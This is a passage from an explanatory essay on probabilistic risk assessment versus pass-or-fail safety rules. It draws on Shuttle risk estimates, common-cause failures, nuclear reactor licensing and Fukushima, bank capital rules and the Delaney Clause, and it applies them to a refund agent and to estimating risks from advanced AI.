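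The ledger causes three quarters of the check's misses. The reviewer misses all of these and 20% of the rest, or 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 80% of the wrong requests that get past the check. The event tree now gives 10 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.8 losses a year, at an expected cost of $40,000. This is four times the original estimate, though neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to model it is to let β be the share of the check's misses whose cause also defeats the reviewer. The reviewer then misses β + (1 − β) × 0.20 of what gets through:

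| β | Reviewer's miss rate | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10% | 28% | $14,000 |
| 25% | 40% | $20,000 |
| 75% | 80% | $40,000 |

The last figure lies outside the range of $3,000 to $33,000. That range allowed for errors in the three inputs but left out the biggest uncertainty, which was whether the analyst should have multiplied them.

As with the self-driving car's sensors, shared causes matter even more when each part is very reliable. If two devices each fail once in 1,000 uses and 5% of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together about 50 times as often as independent devices would. Two of the ten worst scenarios in NASA's model were common-cause failures, one in the electrical power system and one in the auxiliary power units. When analysts re-examined the data for the power units, their estimate of that risk nearly doubled, from 1 in 13,000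 to 1 in 7,350.

### How far off the Shuttle estimates were

In January 1986, on the program's 25th flight, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000.

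A safety officer had instead looked at the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they contrasted numerical probabilities with "engineering judgment". Management's figure is poor evidence against PRA because officials defended it with judgment rather than a calculation from failure data.

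NASA later checked the early estimates. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the modern PRA and 30 years of flight experience to work out how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after the accidents had revealed its main causes. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, set these results beside earlier predictions:

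| Estimate | Risk of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| Engineering judgment, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Past failure data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| PRA of limited scope, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Similar unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

They also estimated that a detailed PRA done just before Challenger, without the knowledge that came from the accidents, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value. If the true risk was still close to 1 in 12, the PRA would have given about 1 in 60. That is a serious error, but management's figure was too low by a factor of about 8,000.

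These comparisons are rough. The 1 in 12 figure comes from a model, and one loss in 25 flights could easily have happened with a risk of either 1 in 12 or 1 in 100. The factor of five also depends on one researcher's judgment of what analysts would have believed before the accidents. But only a far larger error would make the figure of 1 in 100,000 plausible.

The 2009 PRA estimated a 1 in 85 risk of loss per flight, close to the Shuttle's record of two losses in 129 flights. This match is weak evidence of the PRA's accuracy, since its developers knew about both accidents when they built it.

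### Scenarios missing from the tree

A PRA adds up the risk from the scenarios that somebody has listed, so a missing scenario counts as zero. Analysts can also give a listed scenario far too low a probability, and Benjamin and colleagues place both Shuttle accidents in this second group. Engineers already knew that cold could make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints fail, as happened to Challenger, and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter, as happened to Columbia in 2003. Earlier successes had made them overconfident.

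The same pattern appears beyond the Shuttle. Reactor cores have melted about four times as often as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted, partly through accident sequences the study had left out. Among rocket systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28% of launches within a system's first five failed, compared with about 7% of all launches.

Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin by multiplying the calculated risk by a factor for what the analysis has missed. The factor was about 1 for the Delta rocket, which engineers developed from an older rocket with known faults. It was 3 for Atlas and 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers built under extreme time pressure. A company that rushes out a new kind of agent should probably choose a factor towards the higher end, although rockets are an imperfect guide to software.

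If the shop multiplied its original $10,000 estimate by a factor of 4, it would get $40,000, which matches the estimate that accounts for the faulty ledger. But a margin wouldn't help anyone find the fault in the ledger, so it can't replace the search for missing scenarios.

A Boolean check has the same gap, and it gives no number that the shop could increase to allow for the gap. Meeting a new requirement can also add a danger. When NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam, more debris struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to the retrospective estimate.

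### Rare losses and thieves who learn

A loss that happens once in five years is hard to study directly. By the rule of three, the shop would need 15 years without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.2 a year. One year without a loss would be weak evidence, since the chance of it is 82% if the true rate is 0.2 and still 45% if the rate is 0.8.

The parts are easier to test than the whole. The shop could plant 100 wrong requests and measure both miss rates within weeks, as long as some of the requests involved an out-of-date ledger. Feynman writes that engineers usually develop engines this way, testing materials first, then components, then the complete engine. NASA designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once, which made faults expensive to trace.

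Even a short record can support a rough estimate. The space shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of these failures in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses about 500 seconds per engine, so he put the chance of a surprise at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The estimate is crude, but anyone can see its assumptions and change them.

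Past frequencies predict thieves' behavior poorly here, as they did in the audit. A thief who got one request a month past both the check and the reviewer would cost the shop $600,000 a year, or 60 times the original estimate. Analysts need to ask what someone who knew about the safeguards would try next. That thief would also defeat a Boolean check that relied on the same conditions.

### Whether software has a failure probability

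Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to assigning failure probabilities to software. Engineers can count how many of a thousand similar valves wear out and fail in a year, but software doesn't wear out, and an ordinary program does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs in the same state. Leveson argues that in most accidents involving software, the program did what its designers had specified and the specification was wrong, so there is no random failure to assign a probability to.

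NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, failed in 1999 because one organization's software worked in metric units while another organization entered data in imperial units. No component broke, and the same data would have produced the same error every time. An analyst who had assigned the software a failure rate of one in a million would have missed the problem.

A defender of PRA can reply that the probability comes from the circumstances, not the program. The shop's check always makes the same mistake when the ledger is out of date, but this affects only 7.5% of wrong requests. A probability can also express how likely an undiscovered flaw is. Many agents also use language models that choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions.

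NASA estimated the risk from the Shuttle's software. Orr (2015), who reviewed software errors that had put Shuttle crews at risk, reports an estimated 1 in 600 chance that a software error would destroy the vehicle during its first ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. That is about 2% of the total risk of 1 in 12.

The reply shows that such probabilities are meaningful, but not how to find one for new software. Analysts had decades of experience to draw on when they made the 1 in 600 estimate. The shop should treat any figure for new software as a judgment. It also needs a separate search for bad requirements, such as STPA, because testing whether the agent meets the requirements can't show that they are wrong.

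### What a flawed estimate is good for

People who use PRA often concede that the total may be wrong. They defend it because analysts have to write down their assumptions, which others can then criticize, and because it ranks a system's weaknesses even when the total is wrong.

The shop can test the claim about ranking by comparing two improvements. It could train the reviewer to miss only 10% of wrong requests instead of 20%, or have the reviewer use bank statements instead of the ledger.

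| Improvement | Yearly saving if the safeguards fail independently | Yearly saving if they share the faulty ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Train the reviewer | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| Use bank statements | $0 | $30,000 |

If the agent actually makes 20 wrong requests a year, every saving doubles and the ranking stays the same. But if the analyst overlooks the shared ledger, the ranking is reversed. A PRA can rank weaknesses correctly despite large errors in some of its numbers, but not if it leaves out an important connection.

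PRA's record on the Shuttle is similarly mixed. After Columbia, NASA reduced the loss of foam and introduced inspections, repairs and a rescue plan. The estimated risk from debris during ascent fell from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840, and this scenario dropped from first to third in the risk ranking, so managers could see that strikes in orbit now deserved more attention. Before Challenger, however, a PRA would have been wrong by a factor of five. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this error mainly to the dangers that the two accidents later revealed, so the PRA would have ranked those dangers too low.

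The claim about assumptions is better supported. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and NASA used a mathematical model to predict how deep the erosion would go. Because the model was written down, Feynman could show what was wrong with it. Its central formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half. Officials had also claimed a "safety factor of three", because the seal had eroded only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman answered that the designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion was a sign of trouble.

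Written conditions can also be criticized, and the same appendix describes how NASA weakened one of its own. The original rule seems to have allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Cracks then appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the limit, which removed the factor of two. In some later tests, cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds. Officials also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. After each change, the engine still met a condition that now gave the crew less protection.

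### When a few yes-or-no questions predict as well

Critics of complex estimates also argue that simple rules sometimes predict just as well. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question ends the process. A Boolean check is a special case in which any wrong answer leads to a refusal. Doctors in a Michigan hospital used a three-question tree to decide which patients with suspected heart trouble needed intensive care, and made better decisions with it than without it.

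Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, designed a tree for soldiers who must decide whether an approaching vehicle is hostile:

1. If it has more than one occupant, treat it as not hostile.
2. If the only occupant ignores signals to slow down or stop, treat it as hostile.
3. If the occupant obeys, treat the vehicle as hostile only if there is another sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report.

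Keller and Katsikopoulos applied the decision tree to 1,060 incident reports from Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. In 1,053 of these incidents the people in the vehicle were not hostile, but soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The soldiers had relied almost entirely on whether the driver obeyed. The tree would have wrongly classified 78 people as hostile, so they concluded that it would have reduced civilian casualties by more than 60%.

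The estimate assumes that soldiers would have harmed everyone the tree classified as hostile and nobody else. Both assumptions are questionable. Among the 74 lone drivers who ignored signals, for instance, the soldiers caused 10 casualties, not 74. Most of the predicted improvement comes from vehicles with several occupants, which accounted for 183 of the 204 casualties.

A bigger gap is that we can't tell from the reports how many attackers the tree would stop. The other seven incidents were successful suicide attacks, and those reports mention only one attacker each and none of the other warning signs. A rule that called every vehicle harmless would score perfectly on the 1,053 harmless vehicles alone. Keller and Katsikopoulos also recognize that attackers could put two people in a car, and the tree would then classify it as harmless at the first question. They suggest changing the tree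 if this happens, but by then an attack might already have succeeded.

Their review of broader tests found that simple rules did about as well as complex models. Across 20 datasets, a rule that used the most informative fact first was right 76% of the time, the same as linear regression, a standard way of fitting weights to data. Across 51 datasets, regression was slightly more accurate, at 79% to 78%. In tests on 30 datasets, the best complex model beat the best simple rule by four percentage points when it had plenty of data and by only one when it had little.

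More is at stake in banking, where regulators require banks to hold capital that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international rule of 1988, a bank needed £8 of capital for every £100 it lent to companies, however risky the company. A later rule let banks estimate how likely borrowers in each group were to default. A formula then used those estimates to set capital high enough to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000.

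*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) compared these rules in simulations based on corporate defaults from 1920 to 2011. The simple rule never left the whole loan portfolio short of capital. The model-based rule, which estimated risk from the previous five years of defaults, left it short ten times as often as intended. After a few years with few defaults, the estimated risk and the required capital both fell, so the bank held too little capital when defaults rose again.

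But the model-based rule required only two thirds as much capital as the simple rule. A bank with 50% more capital should run short less often under any rule, so the simulation doesn't show that the simple rule made better use of capital. Aikman and colleagues had also removed a minimum default rate that the real model-based rule included. For the riskier B-rated loans, the simple rule fell short too, though less often and by smaller amounts than the model-based rule.

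The evidence from real banks is more direct. In the global financial crisis, simple measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of risk, often predicted failure better than more complex ones. Among methods that combined several measures, a fast-and-frugal tree did about as well as standard regressions.

A measure that predicts well may stop doing so once it becomes a rule. If safe and risky loans require the same capital, a bank has a reason to choose the risky ones, which usually pay more. *The leverage ratio* (Smith, 2020) reports that the excessive risk-taking critics feared seems not to have happened. Supporters of simplicity have not necessarily wanted to abandon risk weighting. In 2012 the economist Andrew Haldane suggested putting the leverage ratio on an equal footing with the other capital ratios, according to the Bank of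 England's *The dog and the frisbee*.

### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain these results by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a method is on average. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample of data to another. Noise is the error that no method can remove. Simple methods usually have more bias because they ignore information, but less variance because they estimate fewer things from the data.

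Suppose 3% of all the shop's refund claims are false, but the true rate for headphones is 5%. The shop could use the overall 3%, which is always wrong by 2 percentage points, or it could estimate the rate from n headphone claims. The second method has no bias, and its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 / n. The two methods have equal errors when

0.0475 / n = 0.02², so n is about 119.

With 50 headphone claims, the separate estimate is typically off by about 3 points, so the shop does better by ignoring the product. With 500 claims, the separate estimate is typically off by only 1 point, so the shop does better by using it.

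Aikman and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which splitting money equally among 25 investments beat complex methods unless those methods had more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data.

The advantage disappears much sooner if the ignored fact is important. Suppose 40% of claims from customers who have made five in a month are false. The overall rate of 3% would be wrong by 37 points, and by the same calculation, even two past claims from such customers would give a better estimate on average. A simple estimate doesn't help either if the relevant danger has never appeared in the data.

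The bias–variance argument supports simple estimates as much as simple rules. A shortage of data is a good reason to estimate fewer things, but not to ignore the size of the loss. The shop can still put its overall 3% into an expected-loss calculation and distinguish a $10 refund from a $50,000 one.

### Estimates for advanced AI

Analysts estimating the risks from advanced AI face most of these problems at once. The systems are new, serious accidents are rare, and some of the danger comes from people who will adapt to the safeguards. Broad bands, such as the orders of magnitude that Wisakanto and colleagues allow, avoid false precision, but disagreements about each step in a chain of events still multiply.

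Suppose two assessors estimate how often an attack will succeed with an AI system's help. The attack has three steps: somebody attempts it, the system gives them useful help, and the attack succeeds. One assessor expects ten attempts a year, a 1 in 10 chance of useful help, and a 1 in 10 chance of success after that, which gives 0.1 successful attacks a year. The other expects one attempt a year and a 1 in 100 chance at each later step, which gives 0.0001. Their estimates are only one band (a factor of 10) apart at each step, but their totals differ by a factor of 1,000.

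Risk estimates from people who know a machine well can differ this much. For the probability that the Shuttle's main engine would fail, Feynman collected estimates of 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers and 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Averaging the two assessors' totals doesn't settle the estimate, because different kinds of average give very different results. The ordinary average is about 0.05 attacks a year, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.003. Adding several language models as assessors might not help much either. If they learned from similar text, they can all make the same mistake, as the check and the reviewer did with the ledger.

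The two assessors might still agree about which safeguards would work better. A safeguard that stopped half of all attempts would halve both estimates, so both assessors could rank it above one that stopped a tenth. But they would disagree about whether to pay for it. If an attack would cause $1 billion of harm, halving the risk is worth $50 million a year on the higher estimate and $50,000 on the lower one. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, only the assessor with the higher estimate would consider it worth buying.

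## What regulators learned from pass-or-fail rules

Regulators have had to approve reactors, food additives and cars while experts disagreed widely about the risks. Many started with pass-or-fail rules because nobody could estimate the risk well. Some later replaced those rules with risk assessment, but most kept part of the old system.

### Accidents chosen in advance

US nuclear regulators wrote many of their early rules without estimating probabilities. According to the NRC, they relied on experience, test results and expert judgment. They assumed things would go wrong and required designers to include systems that could handle the problems. A plant's design basis is the fixed set of accidents and loads that it must be shown to withstand.

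One design-basis accident is a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Designers calculate the effects of breaks in pipes up to the largest in the cooling system. In a standard water-cooled reactor, the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200°F. A design that reaches 2,150°F passes and one that reaches 2,250°F fails, however unlikely the break is.

Designers must also assume that something else fails during the accident. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A*, a list of general design criteria, requires a plant's own power supply to work "assuming a single failure", even if the outside grid is down. Plants therefore have more than one emergency generator.

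This single-failure criterion is a Boolean condition that counts backups without asking how reliable they are. Suppose one working generator is enough to cool the reactor, and generators fail independently. These figures are invented:

| Emergency power | Chance that each generator fails | Chance of no power | Single-failure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good generators | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Pass |
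| Two poor generators | 10% | 1 in 100 | Pass |
| One superb generator | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | Fail |

The criterion gives the first two plants the same result, though one is 100 times more likely to lose power. It rejects the third, which has the lowest risk. In practice, other rules on testing and maintenance should catch the poor generators.

There is still good reason to reject the superb generator, because its failure rate of 0.001% is hard to verify. By the rule of three, its owner would need about 300,000 test starts without a failure to support that figure, compared with about 300 to support 1% for an ordinary generator. An inspector can count generators in a minute, and a second generator gives some protection if the estimate for the first is badly wrong.

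The criterion is weaker against failures with a shared cause. If 5% of the good generators' failures disable both at once, the chance of losing all power rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. The design criteria require designers to consider simultaneous failures of backup parts, but the NRC lists this as a matter for which it has not yet set detailed requirements.

The Salem plant in New Jersey had such a failure in February 1983. Opening either of two circuit breakers would have cut the power that held the control rods out of the reactor. Neither opened when the reactor needed to shut down, because of the same poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

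The NRC has considered replacing the criterion with something based on risk. In 2005 an NRC advisory committee reviewed several alternatives, but it wanted to hear from more of the people affected before deciding whether the benefit would justify the work.

### The first estimate and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was the first systematic attempt to quantify the risk of reactor accidents. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, used event trees and fault trees to study two American plants. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 40 years would have an 18% chance of at least one meltdown.

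The ranking of accidents was more surprising than the total risk. The study found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances followed by equipment failures, and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which designers and regulators had concentrated on. A large break was worse for the cooling system, but the smaller problems were much more common.

Critics objected to the study's summary, which compared the danger from reactors with the danger from meteorites. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more widely. But the group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the stated ranges of error "greatly understated". The data were limited, some of the statistics were poor, and common-cause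 failures were hard to quantify.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of total risk reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread the instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply.

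This was the kind of accident the study had ranked highly, a small leak made worse by human error. The emergency pumps were built to handle a much larger leak and would probably have prevented the meltdown if the operators had left them running as designed. The design basis covered whether the equipment could cool the reactor, but whether the operators understood what was happening mattered more.

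Three Mile Island supports the use of PRA for finding weaknesses, though it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the overall estimate. The Lewis group's criticism of that estimate was also supported by later experience, as reactor cores have since melted about four times as often as the study predicted.

The NRC began to use PRA to look for dangers that the design basis had left out. Its 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, gives the examples of a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating current, and a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically, as at Salem. Both involve more than one failure, so a plant could meet the single-failure criterion and still be unprepared for either. The NRC wrote a separate rule for each in the 1980s.

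In 1995 the NRC adopted a general policy that regulators should use PRA more, but "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach". (A deterministic rule assumes that an accident happens and ignores how likely it is.) Regulators could use PRA to justify dropping requirements that were stricter than necessary or adding new ones.

The policy also states that plants must comply with the existing rules until the NRC changes them. A plant owner who calculates that a required pump contributes almost nothing to safety can therefore ask for a rule change but can't let the pump break. Without this provision, anyone with a favorable estimate could negotiate over any rule.

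### A wave above the limit

When TEPCO, the owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, applied to build it in the 1960s, the design basis for tsunamis was set at about 3.1 m, the height of the largest wave on record nearby. TEPCO raised this limit to 5.7 m after a reassessment in 2002, then to 6.1 m in 2009. The plant met these limits, after TEPCO modified some of the equipment near the sea to match the higher ones.

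On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. The emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than 13 m high flooded the site, where the main buildings stood 10 m above sea level. All but one of the emergency generators stopped working, and three reactors melted down.

The plant's safeguards shared a weakness that the check couldn't reveal. Most of the generators and electrical panels were in low parts of the buildings, and the generators that needed seawater for cooling relied on pumps by the shore. A wave slightly below the limit would have done little damage, but the actual wave was well above it and disabled almost everything at once. The one generator that survived was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, and it supplied enough power to save the plant's other two fueled reactors.

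A yes-or-no limit also does not show how often natural events will exceed it. Suppose a plant can withstand every wave except those so large that they come only once in 1,000 years on average. Over 40 years, it has a 3.9% chance of being hit by such a wave. For ten such plants on different coasts, the chance that at least one is flooded in that time is about 33%, even if all ten pass every inspection.

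TEPCO had reason to doubt its limit because in 2008 its own engineers used a government assessment of where large earthquakes might occur to calculate a possible wave of 15.7 m. The company asked outside experts to study the question further and had not built new defenses when the tsunami came. The check could not reveal this risk because it compared the plant with the official limit, which the new calculation had not changed.

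A PRA might not have prevented the disaster. An analyst who used only a few centuries of local records might have given a 13 m wave a negligible probability, and the total risk estimate would then have been as wrong as the limit. But a good PRA would also have covered what would happen to the generators if a wave did get in. Studying that case leads to cheap improvements, such as watertight doors or a generator on a hill, which are worth having even if nobody can agree on the probability.

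American regulators took a similar lesson from Fukushima. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned emergency orders issued after the accident into general requirements. US plants must have plans and equipment for keeping the fuel cool after an event worse than those they were designed for. The plans don't depend on predicting the event. Plants must also have reliable instruments in their spent fuel pools.

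### A new rule built on risk

On March 25, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. The older rules assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other reactors had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for those designs. Part 53 took effect on April 29, but developers can still use the older rules.

Under Part 53, eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (2026), from the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a developer to perform "a PRA, other SREs, or a combination thereof". SREs are systematic risk evaluations, which need not calculate a probability for every sequence of events. The requirement is therefore slightly looser than many descriptions of Part 53 suggest when they say it puts PRA at the center of licensing. The developer must use the chosen evaluation alongside other accepted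 engineering methods, and the plant must update it at least every five years.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) helps determine which accidents the plant must be able to handle, which equipment matters most, and whether there are enough independent layers of protection. Under the older rules, regulators had decided much of this in advance. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a guide to the change by the law firm K&L Gates, describes PRA as largely complementary under those rules but central under Part 53.

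Part 53 still contains a pass-or-fail test. Developers must choose one or more design-basis accidents and analyze them by deterministic methods. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) limits the dose to 25 rem for a person at the edge of the site during any two hours after the release begins. The same limit applies at the outer edge of a surrounding zone with few residents, for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. Twenty-five rem is roughly 80 times the average American's yearly dose from natural sources.

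In these calculations, the designer may count only on equipment that meets the strictest quality requirements. The designer has to leave out a spare pump that doesn't meet them, even if it would almost certainly work. This makes the calculation deliberately pessimistic, so its result isn't an estimate of the dose anyone would probably receive.

The NRC judges other accidents, from likely to very rare, against a standard based on risk. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires the analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives acceptable to the NRC. The rule gives no number. Developers propose the measures and targets, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. The targets apply to the analysis, and K&L Gates quotes the NRC as saying that a plant doesn't have to show continuously that it meets them while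 it runs.

Part 53 also changes how backups are treated and drops the old general design criteria. According to another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a developer need not always design for a single failure if other measures provide enough protection. These can include natural properties of the reactor, such as a fuel that produces less heat as it gets hotter. But for accidents outside the design basis, the safety analysis can't rely entirely on one piece of equipment, one human action or one procedure, "no matter how robust".

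While drafting the rule, the NRC described its staff's work on an alternative that would rely more on preset design criteria and use PRA only in support. The final rule allows "other" risk evaluations, which leaves some room for developers who don't want a full PRA, but they still have to look for what could go wrong.

It is too early to tell whether Part 53 makes reactors safer. The NRC expects faster and cheaper licensing, and the government ordered much of the NRC's wider program of changes for that purpose. A risk-based rule can save money by removing useless requirements, but also by letting a developer present an optimistic estimate, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the NRC reviews the analysis.

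The July 2026 proposal would extend the use of probabilities to the older rules. It would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", and accompanying guidance would sort events into the two categories mainly by how often they start. Beyond design basis events would get a less conservative analysis. The NRC chose the frequency of the starting event because calculating the frequency of whole accidents would usually take a full risk assessment, which the older rules don't require.

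How often an event starts is an imperfect guide to its risk. Suppose one kind of event starts once in 100 years, but the safeguards against it fail only one time in a million. Another starts once in 100,000 years and disables every safeguard, as the tsunami nearly did. The first leads to an accident once in 100 million years and the second once in 100,000 years, so the rarer event is 1,000 times more dangerous. The guidance would also include qualitative criteria, which might catch such a case. Under the proposal, however, plants could stop considering some events altogether if they aren't credible and no specific rule covers them.

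Another NRC draft, on choosing sites, ties each limit to the harm that exceeding it would cause. Equipment whose failure would do more damage would have to withstand rarer floods and earthquakes. An inspector would still apply a yes-or-no limit, but that limit would be based on a judgment about consequences.

The public had until August 31 to comment on the July proposal, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a narrower rule as the first major reactor rule change finalized under the president's order. That rule lets developers reuse test data from government reactor projects.

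### A ban that ignores the dose

American food law contains a much stricter condition. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a new food additive was safe before they sold it. Representative James Delaney of New York secured an extra provision, now called the Delaney Clause, under which no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress added a similar clause for colorings in 1960.

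The clause doesn't mention dose, probability or benefit. Once a suitable test has shown that an additive can cause cancer, the additive is illegal, whether it would cause one cancer or a million in a billion people.

The word "found" makes the clause depend on the quality of the tests. Suppose a substance gives tumors to 1% of the rats that eat it, and rats never otherwise get this kind of tumor. A laboratory that tests 50 rats has a 39% chance of seeing at least one tumor. With 500 rats, the chance is more than 99%. The same substance is therefore much more likely to be banned after the larger study.

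To make up for using few animals, laboratories give them very large doses. That makes the test more sensitive, but it can also produce cancers through processes that don't happen at the doses people eat.

Chemical detection also improved. Laboratories in the 1950s could typically measure traces in parts per million, and later instruments could find parts per billion or less. The same food, with 0.02 parts per million of a banned substance, might have passed in 1958 and failed in 1990. In practice, "none" had meant "none that we can detect", so a rule that looked fixed became stricter as instruments improved.

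Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, showed how awkward a pass-or-fail rule could become. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning it because rats had developed bladder tumors on a diet of up to 5% saccharin. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and many diabetics relied on it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. Scientists later traced the tumors to a process in rats that they didn't expect to occur in people, and Congress removed the label in 2000.

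The FDA also tried to create an exception for trivial risks. In the 1980s it approved two cosmetic dyes despite evidence from animals that they caused cancer. It estimated the lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes, these estimates would mean at most 27 extra cancers from Red No. 19 and about a 1 in 80 chance of a single extra cancer from Orange No. 17. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the clause for colorings allowed no such exception.

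The Delaney Clause also made the treatment of pesticide residue inconsistent. Regulators could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks when its residue was on raw food. But if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the residue counted as an additive and the clause applied. Tomatoes could therefore be legal even though the tomato paste made from them was not.

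The National Academy of Sciences pointed out in 1987 that the Delaney Clause could make food more dangerous. Suppose an old pesticide that nobody has tested properly gives 1 in 10,000 consumers cancer, and a new one would give cancer to 1 in 5 million. Among 10 million consumers, the old pesticide causes 1,000 cancers and the new one would cause two. If careful tests detect the new one's small effect, the clause bans it for posing any cancer risk at all, without comparing it with the pesticide it would replace, and farmers continue to use the old one.

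The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to avoid this result by allowing pesticides with a negligible risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), an appeals court struck down the EPA's approval of four of them without finding that they were dangerous. The judges held that Congress had written an absolute ban, so only Congress could relax it.

In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act without a single vote against it. The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them. The EPA must now add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home, and consider together any pesticides that harm people in the same way. It normally applies an extra safety factor of ten to protect children. The new standard is looser for tiny cancer risks but stricter in some other ways, because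 the old clause covered only cancer and looked at one substance at a time.

The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in candy and maraschino cherries, in food and in drugs that people swallow. Two studies had found that large amounts caused thyroid tumors in male rats. The FDA said that the process that causes these tumors doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence didn't show a danger from the dye in food, but the clause required it to revoke the approval anyway. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

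### Why keep such a rule?

The best argument for the Delaney Clause, which is usually judged bad science, is that nobody in 1958 could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe. The argument does not assume that every dose is dangerous. Estimates remained poor for decades. When the National Academy of Sciences examined saccharin in 1978, different ways of extrapolating from rats to people gave estimates ranging from less than one extra case of bladder cancer over 70 years to more than a million. A regulator who had to prove that a particular dose was harmful could have argued about it indefinitely.

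The value of the additive matters too. Some dyes only make food more attractive, and companies can often use another. By the cost-based threshold described earlier, a product with almost no benefit justifies almost no risk. Even if the FDA's risk estimate of 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 was right, 27 cancers is a lot of harm for a shade of lipstick, so an expected-loss calculation might also have led to a ban.

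The argument is much weaker for an additive that protects health. Nitrite, for example, helps prevent botulism in cured meat, so a ban that caused more food poisoning could do more harm than a very small cancer risk. The Delaney Clause treats a preservative and a dye alike. Its supporters could answer that Congress can make exceptions, as it did for saccharin, and that an elected body should take responsibility for them. But Congress is slow, and the pesticide problem lasted nine years after the academy's report.

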